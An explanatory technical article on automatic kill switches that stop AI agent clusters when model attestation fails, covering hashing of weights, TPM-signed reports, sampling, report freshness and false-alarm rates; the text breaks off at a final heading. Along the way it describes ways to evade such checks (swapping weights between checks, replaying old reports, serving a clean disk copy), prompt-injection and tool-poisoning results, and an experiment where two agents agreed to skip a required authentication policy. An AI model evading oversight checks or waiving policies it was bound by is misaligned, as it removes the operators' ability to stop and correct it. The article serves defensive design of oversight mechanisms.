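# Automatic kill switches for AI agent clusters when attestation fails

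## What an attestation-triggered kill switch is

An attestation-triggered kill switch is a safety mechanism that automatically stops AI agents when a check shows that the model, code or machine behind them differs from the one their operator approved. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on other systems as well as produce text. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes agents inside a company that call outside services and run code under their own credentials, carry out long sequences of steps without returning to a person, and hand subtasks to further agents that they spawn. An agent cluster is a group of many agents running together on shared machines, often passing work and data to one another.

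Kill switches are much older than AI. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, define one as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that an organisation believes are contributing to a harmful event. They point to refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process under hazardous conditions. US policymakers have recently proposed requiring kill switches for AI. For agents, the definition must also require that the switch end their ability to act whether or not they cooperate, so a message asking an agent to finish up does not qualify.

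Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on fifty servers, twenty to a server. The agents answer customers, edit code and pay invoices, and all of them run on copies of one approved model. The company keeps a list of approved model hashes. A model hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weight files, which hold the numbers that training produced, and it changes if any byte of those files changes. Then one server reports a hash that is not on the list, while the other forty-nine report the approved model's hash. Nothing else looks wrong, and the twenty agents on that server keep working as before.

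A complete kill switch would take this case through five steps:

1. Measure. A component on the server hashes the weights and signs the result, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed on the way.
2. Verify. A separate service checks the signature, compares the hash with the approved list and finds no match.
3. Decide. A policy turns "no match" into an order, which might cover the twenty agents, or every agent that took work from them, or nobody until a second reading arrives.
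4. Enforce. Something with power over the agents carries out the order by killing their processes, closing their network connections, revoking their credentials or cutting off their access to the model.
5. Settle. The cluster comes to rest in a degraded mode, a reduced state in which some functions continue (logging, say) while the affected agents' power to act stays withdrawn or narrowed.

No published measurement appears to cover the whole sequence from a mismatched hash to a stopped cluster. Researchers and companies have built systems that each cover part of it.

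### The roles in attestation

Attestation means producing signed evidence of what a machine is running, so that another party can check it. The practice comes from trusted computing, an industry effort to equip ordinary computers with a chip that can use a protected key to sign a record of the software the machine has loaded.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the field a common vocabulary. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It distinguishes three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence, typically by comparing it with reference values, and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses the result to decide how to treat the attester. In the example, the odd server is the attester,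 the checking service is the verifier, and the approved list supplies the reference values. Within the attester, the document also separates the part that takes the measurement from the part being measured. This matters for agents because a program that has changed can't be relied on to report the change.

In the document's examples, the relying party is an outside system that withholds something from a machine not known to be in a good state. A bank's system refuses to transact with the machine, or a hospital's system refuses to send it health records. For a kill switch, the relying party must be able to stop the agents. It could be the scheduler that runs their jobs, the gateway through which they reach the model, or the service that issues their credentials. If the verdict goes only to a dashboard, the company can monitor the agents but not stop them automatically.

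Birkholz and colleagues also give the verifier and the relying party separate policies, which may have different owners. The verifier's policy determines whether the evidence passes, and the relying party's policy determines what happens next. Deciding that a hash is not on the list is therefore separate from deciding to stop the agents, and a company can get the first decision right and the second wrong.

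How the result reaches the relying party also matters. In what the document calls the passport model, the attester receives the result, presents it to relying parties itself, and may keep a copy for reuse. This works well for admission to a network but poorly for a kill switch, because a server whose weights changed at two o'clock may still hold a good result from five minutes earlier. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the attester's evidence to the verifier and gets the result directly, so it does not depend on the suspect machine to report its own failure.

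RFC 9334 lists three ways the passport process can fail. The evidence may fail the verifier's policy, the result may fail the relying party's policy, or the relying party may get no result because the verifier is unreachable. An unreachable verifier gives no information about the model, but the switch must still either refuse further action, which is called failing closed, or allow it, which is called failing open.

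One use case in the document comes close to a kill switch. Some malware keeps control of a device by preventing it from rebooting. A watchdog timer in protected hardware counters this by forcing a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results about the system's health. The watchdog needs no stop message, because the absence of fresh results triggers the reboot, and it needs no help from the software it interrupts.

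### What a mismatch may indicate

Comparing two hashes shows only whether they match. A model with one flipped bit and an entirely different model both produce fingerprints with no useful resemblance to the approved one, so several quite different faults could have caused the report from the odd server.

Attestation can fail because an attacker has swapped the model's weights for another model's or altered them slightly. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) warns that adversaries can do either while the model still appears to work. An engineer may also have loaded an unapproved fine-tune, a version of the model with some further training. The same paper proposes that each derived model carry its own attestation, bound to the verified state of its predecessor. Under such a scheme, even a harmless fine-tune fails the check until somebody registers it. A faulty update may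 have left the server with an old version or a half-written file, or the storage may have corrupted the weights. Finally, the server may be running the correct model, but somebody forgot to add the new hash to the approved list.

Only the first of these requires an attacker. If the list is wrong, the agents are fine and stopping them only does harm. The company cannot tell from the hash alone which case it is in.

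A match can also be misleading. Nguyen and Husain (2026) describe *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a security design for agents that work across organisations, in which the calling agent's own host reports which model, tools and instructions the agent is running. They accept that this check can detect unauthorised changes on a trustworthy host but cannot by itself detect false reports from a compromised one. An attacker who controls whatever computes the hash can keep sending the approved value.

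### Attestation, monitoring and the human button

A monitor that assesses the agents' behaviour can also trigger a kill switch, and so can a person pressing a button. These two triggers and attestation failure detect different things, although people sometimes discuss the three as rival ways of doing one job.

Attestation can catch a change that has no visible symptoms. Nguyen and Husain tested this in a simulated federation of organisations. In one attack, a different model replaced the approved one. Without the attestation check, nothing stopped the attack in any of 75 trials, because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, "simply does its job" and there was no misconduct to detect. With the check, every trial ended in refusal. Checking the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, raised the share of prompt-editing attacks stopped from 27% to 100%.

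In the same experiment, the attestation check made little difference against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. About half of these attacks failed with no defence in place, and about half failed with the check on. The model, tools and system prompt were the approved ones throughout, so the check found no mismatch. These results cover only verification and refusal. The testbed ran simple comparisons inside one process, once, as a request entered the federation, and never had to halt an agent mid-task.

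Another approach is to monitor what an agent does while it runs. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a monitoring system for shared scientific computing clusters. Probes in each machine's operating system record which files an agent opens, which network addresses it contacts and which programs it launches. A central verifier compares this record with a profile of what the agent's task permits. Depending on the severity of the breach, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut it off from shared files, suspend its job, or terminate the job and revoke its credentials. In tests it detected four kinds of hijacking, including attacks through poisoned data files and a compromised tool. The hijacked agents held valid credentials and their weights were unchanged, so checking a hash of the model would not have revealed any of the attacks.

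However, AEGIS can act only after a breach. In the tests, the median amount of data that left the system before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is very little data, but enough to hold a payment order. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the profile, since behavior the profile omits does not count as a violation. They call their method "behavioral attestation", which RFC 9334 allows because it counts telemetry as evidence. It is clearer to use "attestation" for checks on what is running and "monitoring" for checks on what it does. Sentry is a commercial example of monitoring, which NVIDIA (2026) describes as containing threats "in milliseconds" from a hardware layer isolated from the agents.

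*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for registering agents' identities on a blockchain, locates the gap between the two methods rather exactly. Let *w\** be an agent's registered weights and *H(w\*)* their hash on the public record. An adversary replaces them with different weights *w′*. If the hash function is sound, *H(w′)* differs from *H(w\*)* except with negligible probability. But the public record still shows *H(w\*)*, so the swap stays hidden until somebody hashes the weights that are actually loaded. The scheme deliberately never discloses the raw weights again after deployment, and its guarantee assumes a change in behaviour instead. Over some period of observation, at least one measured attribute *a* must move away from its baseline by more than a threshold τ:

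|observed(*a*) − baseline(*a*)| > τ

The guarantee does not cover a swap that keeps every attribute within τ, which is exactly when a fresh hash is useful. The hash is useless against prompt injection, but the monitor might detect it.

A person can act on things that neither method takes as input, such as a customer's complaint, a call from another company's security team, or unease about what an approved model is doing within its rules. But a person is slow and cannot see altered weights without an instrument. Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone has to establish before ordering a shutdown: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to confirm that it worked. If the termination target (the longest time allowed between the fault and the point after which no new effect can occur)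 is a few seconds, nobody can work through those questions during the incident. The designers of an automatic switch have to answer them in advance, for incidents they have not yet seen.

### Refusing to start and stopping

Much of the existing work on attestation concerns checks made before anything runs. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a platform for running agents in the cloud, which continues booting only if verification succeeds. RFC 9334 describes a manufacturer that releases a model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that has passed attestation.

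Stopping an agent is easiest before it starts, when it holds no credentials, has no payments in progress and has launched no other programs. The system only has to refuse to start it. The check can take a minute if necessary, and a false alarm only causes a delay. These advantages are gone once the agent is working. The switch then has to find everything the agent has started and revoke everything it has been given, while the agent may still be acting, and a false alarm interrupts real work.

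In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, Metere (2026) describes building both halves for scientific computing clusters while at the company that develops the runtime, Enclawed. A gate allows or refuses each launch based on the site's policy and the text of the command, and refuses any launch it cannot fully parse. In a test with sixteen agents, it denied all 24 launches prompted by planted instructions and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. None of the 23 other systems Metere surveyed supervised a job after it started.

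Enclawed does so with leases, which are permissions that expire unless renewed. A supervisor wraps each process of a parallel job and checks its lease every tenth of a second. It pauses the process when the lease lapses, and kills it when a hardware security device on the machine reports tampering. If an agent launches a simulation, the launcher can place it outside the agent's process group, so a signal to the group would pause the agent but leave the simulation running. The supervisor therefore traces the whole process tree, and before a kill it freezes the tree and reads it again in case a process has just started a child. In an attack on an early version, fifteen simulation processes outlived their supervisors.

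Enclawed is the closest built example of the chain, but it would not trigger in the case of the odd server. The device reports on its own integrity and does not hash the model. If somebody swapped the weights on a machine whose device was intact, Enclawed would keep renewing the leases. Adding a model hash to the signed message that renews each lease looks like the obvious fix, provided that something on the machine can be trusted to compute the hash correctly while the model is running.

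## Checking that the running model is the approved one

Adding a model hash to Enclawed's lease renewals would mean computing the hash while the server is in use. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte, so hashing them may take minutes. The hash would also need to cover the copy in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, whereas most checking tools hash the files on disk.

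### From weight files to a signed hash

The simplest method feeds the weight files through a hash function from the first byte to the last. Each step needs the result of the step before, so adding processors doesn't make it faster. A Merkle tree lets processors share the work. The measuring program cuts the weights into chunks and hashes each chunk separately. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. Eight chunks give eight hashes, then four, then two, then one. Changing any byte changes the hash of its chunk and every hash on the path from there to the root.

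Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built such a tree for GPUs in *Sentry*, which is unrelated to NVIDIA's monitoring product of the same name. Each GPU thread hashes one 8,192-byte chunk, and a second program combines the hashes into a root. The machine-learning framework PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, so they compared several ways of accessing them. Copying the layers into one continuous block before hashing requires as much spare memory as the model occupies. Hashing them in place needed only 54 MB extra for an 8.6 GB model and was usually faster.

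A tree can also show which chunks of two models differ, if the company keeps the approved model's chunk hashes as well as the root. One bad chunk in a million suggests failing storage or a small deliberate edit. If every chunk differs, the server is probably running another model, or a version that somebody has retrained throughout. Gan and Ghodsi's method can also produce a hash for each layer, which would show whether fine-tuning changed any layers it was meant to leave alone. These comparisons narrow down the causes of a mismatch, but they can't distinguish an accident from an attack.

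The next step is to sign the root with a key that the machine's ordinary software cannot read. The chip used in trusted computing, called a trusted platform module (TPM), holds such a key. It also has registers that software can add to but cannot set to a value of its choice. Adding a measurement replaces the register's value as follows, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings of bytes:

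new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. The verifier requests evidence by sending a nonce, a random number it uses only once. The chip signs the register's value together with the nonce. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the value with its reference value. Without the nonce, a compromised server could resend an earlier valid response.

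Reference values ideally come from the model's publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a signing format that lists a hash for every file in a model's bundle. The list can cover the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads), and one signature protects all of it. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC Catalog this way. A company can use these signatures to verify what the publisher released, but Sharif points out in a draft specification submitted to the IETF that signing files at rest does not cover the outputs a model later produces.

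Even an honest server may hold different bytes in GPU memory from those in the file, because serving software can convert weights to a lower precision or split them across several GPUs. Two programs can also compute different roots from identical weights if one lets a chunk run across two layers and the other starts a new chunk at each layer. An operator therefore needs a reference value for each way it loads the model, and any missing value will cause a false alarm.

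### What else to measure

The same base model can behave quite differently with a different adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises it. The system prompt and the tools matter just as much, as does the agent's code, which determines when to call the model and what to do with its answers. That code usually comes in a container, a package that also holds the libraries it needs. The container runs on top of the operating system and the machine's firmware. The GPU has its own firmware, and an operator who relies on the GPU's protected mode has to check that the mode is on.

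These parts differ widely in size and in how often they change. A company may edit a prompt every day but update firmware twice a year. It makes sense to hash each part separately and then sign the hashes together, so that the company can change a prompt without rehashing a terabyte of weights. Separate hashes also let the company respond differently to an edited prompt and a replaced model.

Tools are the hardest part to check. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest, as a speculative extension, that the initial measurement could include an agent's tools if the set is fixed at start-up for the whole session. They acknowledge that nobody has deployed a solution for agents that load tools during a session. A tool on another company's server is harder still, because the operator can hash the tool's description but the code behind it may change without notice.

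### The cost of hashing everything

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 GB one after another, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s. At 2 GB/s, checking a terabyte takes 500 seconds.

A slow hash function can make the check take much longer. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing their 8.6 GB GPT2-XL model on a CPU takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm. At the slowest rate, about a third of a gigabyte per second, a terabyte would take fifty minutes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, is faster on recent CPUs because they have special instructions for it.

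With a Merkle tree, 64 streams hashing at 2 GB/s each would finish in about 8 seconds, if memory and storage can keep up. They may not, because the streams would need 128 GB/s in total, and Spoczynski and Melara put typical CPU memory bandwidth at 100 GB/s, though large servers have more. If the weights have to be read from a drive, its read speed limits how fast they can be hashed.

GPUs are much faster at hashing. NVIDIA reports that its hashing library processes 388 to 891 GB/s on a single GPU when working on 8 KB pieces. The table uses the lower figure for a terabyte spread over thirteen GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

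| Method | Assumed rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One CPU stream | 2 GB/s | 500 s |
| Any number of streams reading from one drive | 10 GB/s | 100 s |
| 64 CPU streams, limited by memory | 100 GB/s | 10 s |
| 64 CPU streams, no other limit | 128 GB/s | 8 s |
| 13 GPUs, each hashing its own share | 388 GB/s each | 0.2 s |

The last row is optimistic because it relies on a vendor's benchmark and assumes that the GPUs have nothing else to do. Generating text also requires reading the weights from GPU memory repeatedly, so a full hash would compete with the agents' own work. Gan and Ghodsi's headline figure of 269 times the speed of a CPU was for another hash function. With SHA-256, their best speed-up on an A100, a data-centre GPU, was about 52 times. Still, hashing all the weights in a second or so looks feasible on GPUs but not on CPUs.

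### Checking a random sample

A cheaper option is to hash only some of the chunks. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the chunks differ from the approved ones, and that the verifier picks *k* chunks at random. Each pick misses the alteration with probability 1 − *f*, so the probability of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With *f* at 1% and *k* at 300, this comes to about 95%. If the chunks are a megabyte each, the check reads 300 MB and takes 0.15 seconds at 2 GB/s, compared with 500 seconds for the whole terabyte. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* picks.

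By the same rule, sampling is unlikely to catch a very small change. If one chunk in a million differs, 300 picks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require reading 95% of the model, so the verifier might as well read all of it. Smaller chunks don't help, because the chance of finding a single altered byte equals the share of the weights that the verifier reads.

Repeating the check helps if the change lasts. A verifier that checks 300 new chunks every second, in random order and without repeats, gets through a million chunks in 56 minutes and finds the altered one after 28 minutes on average. That may be fast enough to detect failing storage, but it is far too slow for a kill switch that has to act within seconds.

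Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a different model or a version retrained throughout, because either will differ from the approved model in nearly every chunk, and checking a handful of chunks will expose it. Sampling will probably miss an attacker's change to a few weights.

The verifier also has to choose the chunks unpredictably. With a Merkle tree, the server can answer each request by sending the chunk and the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. For a million chunks, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. But neither this check nor hashing the whole file detects a compromised server that keeps a clean copy of the approved model on disk, answers every request from it, and runs something else on the GPU.

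### Between loading and running

A server may verify the weights at nine o'clock and still be using them at five, and no one can tell from the nine o'clock hash whether the weights changed in between. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

Part of the gap arises during loading. In the usual arrangement that Spoczynski and Melara describe, the CPU hashes the weights before they move to the GPU, where nothing checks them again. The loading program can also add to the problem. An example loader that they print reads the model file and hashes it, then opens the file again to load the weights. If somebody replaces the file between the two reads, the program checks one model and loads another. Loading the bytes it has already hashed would fix this.

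Gan and Ghodsi hash the weights after they reach GPU memory, so the check covers changes to the stored file and changes made while the weights are being loaded. Their threat model leaves out anything that alters the weights afterwards.

Protected memory makes it harder to change a model's weights after they have been checked. A confidential virtual machine is a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the rest of the host, including the software that manages virtual machines. A confidential GPU extends this protection to the weights by communicating with the virtual machine over an encrypted channel and rejecting requests from anywhere else. If a program inside this boundary hashes the weights, only something else inside the boundary should be able to change them later. The serving software and its bugs remain a risk, as does the hardware, since researchers have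 broken attestation hardware in the past. Spoczynski and Melara say that faster hashing is available now for their design, but that hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification await future Intel technology.

The other remedy is to measure again. *AttestLLM* (2025) does this for models that run on a user's own device. A timer in a protected part of the device requests a check of a few selected layers each time the model has generated a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. This is a form of sampling, so the same arithmetic applies. If such a system picked four of eighty layers at random for each check, a single altered layer would have a 95% chance of going undetected in one check and a 36% chance in twenty.

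*AttestLLM* also uses a supervisor beneath the operating system to watch the memory pages that belong to the model's program. If anything modifies those pages, the supervisor blocks execution. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, so a write to them is suspicious, and detecting a write takes much less computation than hashing a terabyte of data. Detection also triggers a stop directly, although only for one model on one device.

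Where the system relies on repeated hashing, the interval between checks limits what it can catch. An example command in Spoczynski and Melara re-verifies a running model every 30 seconds. A lasting change would go unnoticed for 15 seconds on average and 30 at worst, plus the time the hash takes. An attacker who swapped the weights for ten seconds and then restored them would escape detection two times out of three, even without knowing when the checks occur.

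### Omega

Omega, the cloud platform described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, combines many of these pieces. It runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, with a confidential GPU for the model, and builds up trust in layers:

1. The processor measures a small trusted monitor before the virtual machine starts.
2. The monitor measures the firmware and the system software as they load, and compares them with reference values.
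3. The system software asks the GPU for its own attestation, which establishes the device's identity, its firmware version and whether it supports protected operation.
4. A user sends a nonce and receives a report signed by the processor. The report includes the nonce and a hash of the GPU's report, so one signature ties the two devices together.
5. When an application first runs, Omega's attestation service hashes the model, any adapters and the agent code.

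The GPU's report describes the device and does not include a hash of the weights. Software in the virtual machine provides that hash, and a verifier can trust it only because the processor has attested to that software.

Omega then stores the results. For later requests, it hashes only the user's input, the user's policy and the agent's output, and combines these hashes with the stored ones. In tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting the input and output added about 0.2 seconds, so Omega can produce frequent reports without repeating the slower measurements.

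Reusing a stored hash is a problem for a kill switch, however, because a report signed at noon may contain a model hash from eight in the morning. Omega assumes that a component still matches its measurement after passing, and doesn't try to defend against a later compromise. An operator could discard the stored hash and measure the model again at intervals, but at Omega's recorded speed each repeat would take about 15 seconds, which exceeds a termination target of a few seconds.

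The prototype is also incomplete, and its designers evaluated it without trusted boot or the privilege levels that are supposed to keep agents away from the monitor. They did verify the attestation protocol with an automated prover, which showed that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works, and it does not cover whether the system will be available when needed.

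### Agent Trust Infrastructure

The design by Nguyen and Husain runs the check much closer to the moment an agent acts, just before its model runs. Besides the model swaps and edited prompts described earlier, it stopped every attempt to replace a tool with a poisoned version. Even without the check, 81% of those attempts had failed.

Comparing the model and tools took 0.2 microseconds on average. A hash function running at 2 GB/s would process only 400 bytes in that time, so the monitor is comparing short descriptions of what the agent runs rather than the weights. It identifies a tool by its module and function name, so an altered function that kept its name would presumably pass.

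The more important limitation for a cluster is that the simulation checks each request only on entry. If the first agent passes the work to a second, which passes it to a third, nothing checks what the later two are running. When a request crosses into another organisation, the simulation checks only whether that organisation has lost its trusted status. If the agents on the server with the unapproved hash received all their work from agents on good servers, they would never be checked. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment would attest the receiving agent at every crossing between organisations.

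Omega's measurements are backed by hardware but reused, while Nguyen and Husain's check runs right before the model does but relies on what the host reports. A kill switch would need a hardware-backed check that runs right before the model does. It would also need ordinary code outside the model, not the agents, to compare the running model with the approved one and act on the result. Kurtz and Krawiecka recount an experiment in which two agents, told to authenticate each other, agreed to skip the procedure in one direction despite a policy requiring it. The researchers who ran it concluded that the language models had treated the policy as negotiable.

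### Tying an action to the machine that produced it

After something has gone wrong, a hash of the running model also helps the company work out which payments and messages came from the altered copy. The agent's log may not be enough, because the software that writes it may also have been altered.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes binding each record to the state of the machine. When an agent completes an action, the system hashes the outcome with a fresh nonce and includes the hash in the data the TPM signs. The signature covers both the outcome and the TPM's registers, one of which holds a measurement of the model.

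In a small test, a verifier accepted a good record, marked evidence as "contested" when the model measurement had changed, and marked it as "expired" when somebody replayed an old signature. It also rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine signature. Distinguishing contested from expired evidence is useful for automatic stops because a changed model and a stale report may call for different responses.

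Sokolov used an emulated TPM and a made-up value in place of a hash of real weights, so the test demonstrates the protocol but not its security. The binding also doesn't let an investigator reproduce an action's output, because model output is usually partly random. It links a particular outcome to a particular machine state, which is enough to separate suspect payments from sound ones.

### What a matching hash leaves open

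If all of this works, the company can apply what it learned from testing the approved model to the running copy, but it learns nothing new about how the model behaves.

Prompt injection still works on an approved model. Omega's designers planted malicious instructions in the context of an open model, GPT OSS 120B. Across five types of attack, 90% to 100% of attempts succeeded when the agent ran without restrictions. Omega stopped every attempt, entirely through separate rules, enforced outside the model, about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. For one type of attack, the rule was just to ask the user for confirmation. The designers wrote both the attacks and the rules and used mock tools, so the result probably overstates how well Omega works.

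Approved agents can also do harm together. In one attack that Nguyen and Husain simulated, a request combined a student's private records from two university offices into a single file. With every blocking check switched on, the system stopped only 32% of these attempts. Each agent was running the right model, and the request looked just like a legitimate task that needed both offices.

Finally, the approved model may itself misbehave. If somebody planted a backdoor during training, before the publisher signed the weights, the hash will still match. It will also match if the model simply makes a bad decision. Kurtz and Krawiecka explain why attestation is weaker here than for ordinary software. When a program has fixed code and follows a predictable path, verifying the code comes close to verifying what it will do. An agent's actions depend on reasoning that nobody can write down in advance,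 so a company can verify every byte of the model and still not know what the agent will do next. Catching misbehavior by an approved model takes monitoring of the kind AEGIS performs.

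## Deciding whether a failed check should stop the agents

Engineers may need hours to find out whether an attack, a flipped bit or a bug in the measuring software caused a mismatch. Getting used to blaming bugs makes it easier for them to miss an attack. But if they treat every bug as an attack, they will interrupt so much work that somebody eventually turns the checks off.

When a check fails, the company has to decide whether to stop the agents before it knows the cause. It can write the rule for this in advance, using only the information available from the verifier within about a second, and investigate the cause afterwards. Engineers can learn what harmless failures look like by first running the checks for a month without letting them stop anything.

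### Five kinds of failure

People use "failed attestation" for at least five different events. In only one of them does the company learn anything about the model.

| What happens | Possible causes | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| A valid, recent report contains an unapproved hash | Swapped or corrupted weights, an unregistered version, an outdated list | Stop that server's agents at once, then measure again |
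| The signature is invalid | A forged or damaged message, a key the verifier doesn't know | Discard the report and request another; stop at the deadline |
| The report is too old | A slow network, a busy server, a replayed message | Request a new report; stop at the deadline |
| No report arrives | A crash, a network fault, an attacker blocking reports | Ask again; stop at the deadline |
| Nobody can reach the verifier | An outage, a network fault, an attack on the verifier | Try another verifier; stop at the deadline |

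The deadline is the longest time a server's agents may keep working after the server's last good report. A lease enforces this limit. A good report renews the lease, an unapproved hash cancels it, and any other event leaves it to expire.

An unapproved hash in a valid report justifies stopping the agents immediately, because the machine's protected key signed the report and waiting would not fix most of the possible causes. The verifier can check the hash against a list of retired versions. If it matches one, the server has probably missed an update, but its agents should still stop because an attacker may have restored an old model with a known weakness.

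If a single bad signature stopped a server, anyone who can send messages to the verifier could halt a fifty-server cluster with fifty forged messages. The opposite mistake is to let a bad report pass. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-3674* (2023) describes such a flaw in Keylime, an open-source attestation system. When the signature on a machine's report was invalid, Keylime's verifier logged an error but did not mark the machine as untrusted.

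The order of the tests matters too. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic signal for a green light. The roadside computer may grant the request only if its own integrity check has passed, the evidence is recent enough, and the decision comes before the vehicle arrives. A gate that checked only the latest pass or fail result would miss stale evidence and give the same refusal for tampering and lateness. When several conditions fail together, the scheme reports tampering first, then staleness, then lateness.

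A kill switch should check an attestation report's signature and age before its hash. Otherwise an attacker could get a healthy server stopped by recording a genuine report before a model update and replaying it afterwards, when its hash is no longer approved. The verifier should also pass on the reason for its verdict. Under RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, an attestation result can carry detailed claims as well as a plain yes or no.

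### How old a report may be

A nonce puts a limit on the age of a signature. If the verifier sends one at noon and gets it back inside a valid report, the machine must have signed the report after noon. It may have computed the hash much earlier, though, so the limit on the age of the hash has two parts:

age of hash ≤ (time now − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time of hashing)

The verifier can time the reply with its own clock, but it has to rely on the machine for the time between hashing the weights and signing. If the reply takes one second and the machine hashed its weights 15 seconds before signing, the hash may be 16 seconds old. With a stored hash like Omega's, the time between hashing and signing can be hours.

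Timestamps need no request from the verifier, because the machine signs the time along with its measurements. But the machine's clock and the verifier's clock have to agree. If they can differ by a second, an age limit of half a second will make healthy servers look stale. The machine's clock also has to resist tampering, and Birkholz and colleagues note that in many protected environments the only available clock sits outside the protection. An attacker who controlled that clock could set it forward, collect an hour's worth of reports about the approved model, then swap the model and send each report as its timestamp came due.

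RFC 9334 describes a third method, in which a central service regularly broadcasts an identifier and every machine includes the latest one in its reports. The verifier then doesn't have to track a separate nonce for each machine. Broadcasts reach machines at slightly different times, so the verifier should accept the last few identifiers to avoid rejecting good reports. An attacker can make all of a server's reports look stale by blocking the broadcasts to it, or get old evidence accepted as fresh by delaying the broadcasts to the verifier. For a kill switch, a separate nonce for each check seems worth the extra bookkeeping.

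The interval between checks also matters. Nikou and colleagues used Keylime to check their roadside computer every two seconds and combined the measured delays with a driving simulator. They calculated whether the evidence would be good enough in 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age. It was good enough in 46 with a check every two seconds, but in only 24 with a check every ten seconds, the longest gap their verifier allows.

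Their analysis also shows that too short an age limit can hide late decisions. If the evidence predates the request and the age limit is no longer than the time allowed for a decision, any late decision also rests on evidence that is too old, and the system reports it as stale. An operator would then check machines more often when the problem was a slow verifier. Nikou and colleagues had set the two limits equal, so their own system could never have reported a late decision.

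### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company checks 10,000 machines every second, and one check in a million fails although nothing is wrong. The company would run 864 million checks a day and get 864 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds. If someone swaps a model once a year, about one alarm in 315,000 is genuine.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to require several failures in a row before stopping the agents. If the errors are independent and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of failing wrongly, the chance of two false alarms in a row is one in a trillion, and each further failure required makes it a million times smaller.

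| Failures required | False alarms with 10,000 machines | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| One | 864 a day | None |
| Two in a row | One every 3 years | 1 second |
| Three in a row | One every 3 million years | 2 seconds |

On these assumptions, requiring a second failure provides nearly all the benefit, and requiring a third adds another second of delay for little gain. Requiring three failures in a row also lets an attacker run other weights for two checks, restore the approved ones for the third, and repeat. A rule that stops the agents after any three failures in the last five checks would catch this and would still almost never trigger by chance.

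The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. A dropped message is usually a one-off, but a wrong entry in the approved list causes the same failure every second until somebody corrects it. If 1% of the false failures have a lasting cause, about nine a day will continue however many times the check is repeated. If one bad update reaches all 10,000 machines, they will all fail three checks in a row and trigger the rule only two seconds later than they would have triggered the simpler one.

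It therefore makes sense to count each kind of failure separately. Lost and late reports probably make up most false failures, and the deadline already leaves time to ask again. Healthy machines should report an unapproved hash much less often. If this happened once in a billion checks, stopping on the first such report would cause fewer than one needless stop a day across the 10,000 machines. If the true rate is much higher, the company should find out why before it lets the switch stop any agents.

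### Experience with Keylime

The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and operators of continuous attestation have published little data that could replace it. Most published experience is with Keylime. Its verifier regularly requests signed reports from each machine's TPM and compares the files the machine has used with an approved list. According to Keylime's documentation, a machine enters a failed state if it uses a file that has changed or is not on the list. A routine update can cause this by changing a listed file or adding a new one.

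*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case study of Keylime in which Ruffin and colleagues showed experimentally that unexpected operating system updates cause healthy machines to fail attestation. They also found five weaknesses that let an attacker avoid detection. Generating the policies dynamically reduced both problems. The summary gives no rates, so a company would have to count its own false alarms during the trial period.

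Other false failures come from bugs. In a report on Red Hat's bug tracker, a machine failed attestation after running two scripts signed with different keys, although running either script alone caused no failure. The bug appeared on machines with a physical TPM but not on one with an emulated TPM, so a company that tested only on emulated TPMs would have missed it. Repeating the check does not help with a bug like this.

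The attestation service can also break. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, describes a failure after an upgrade to Keylime 7.12.0. Earlier versions had stored each machine's registration in a different data format from the one the upgraded service required. When a machine tried to register, the service hit an error and the Keylime program on the machine failed, even though nobody had changed the machine's own software.

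Continuous attestation can still work at scale. Peters and Almasi (2021) describe how IBM's cloud uses Keylime to check firmware and operating system components before customers' work starts and to keep challenging machines during normal operation. These components change fairly rarely. Model weights should be even easier to check, because they change only when the company releases a new version, whereas an operating system may update dozens of files overnight. Frequent edits to prompts and agent code will probably cause more of the false alarms.

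### Updating a model without stopping the cluster

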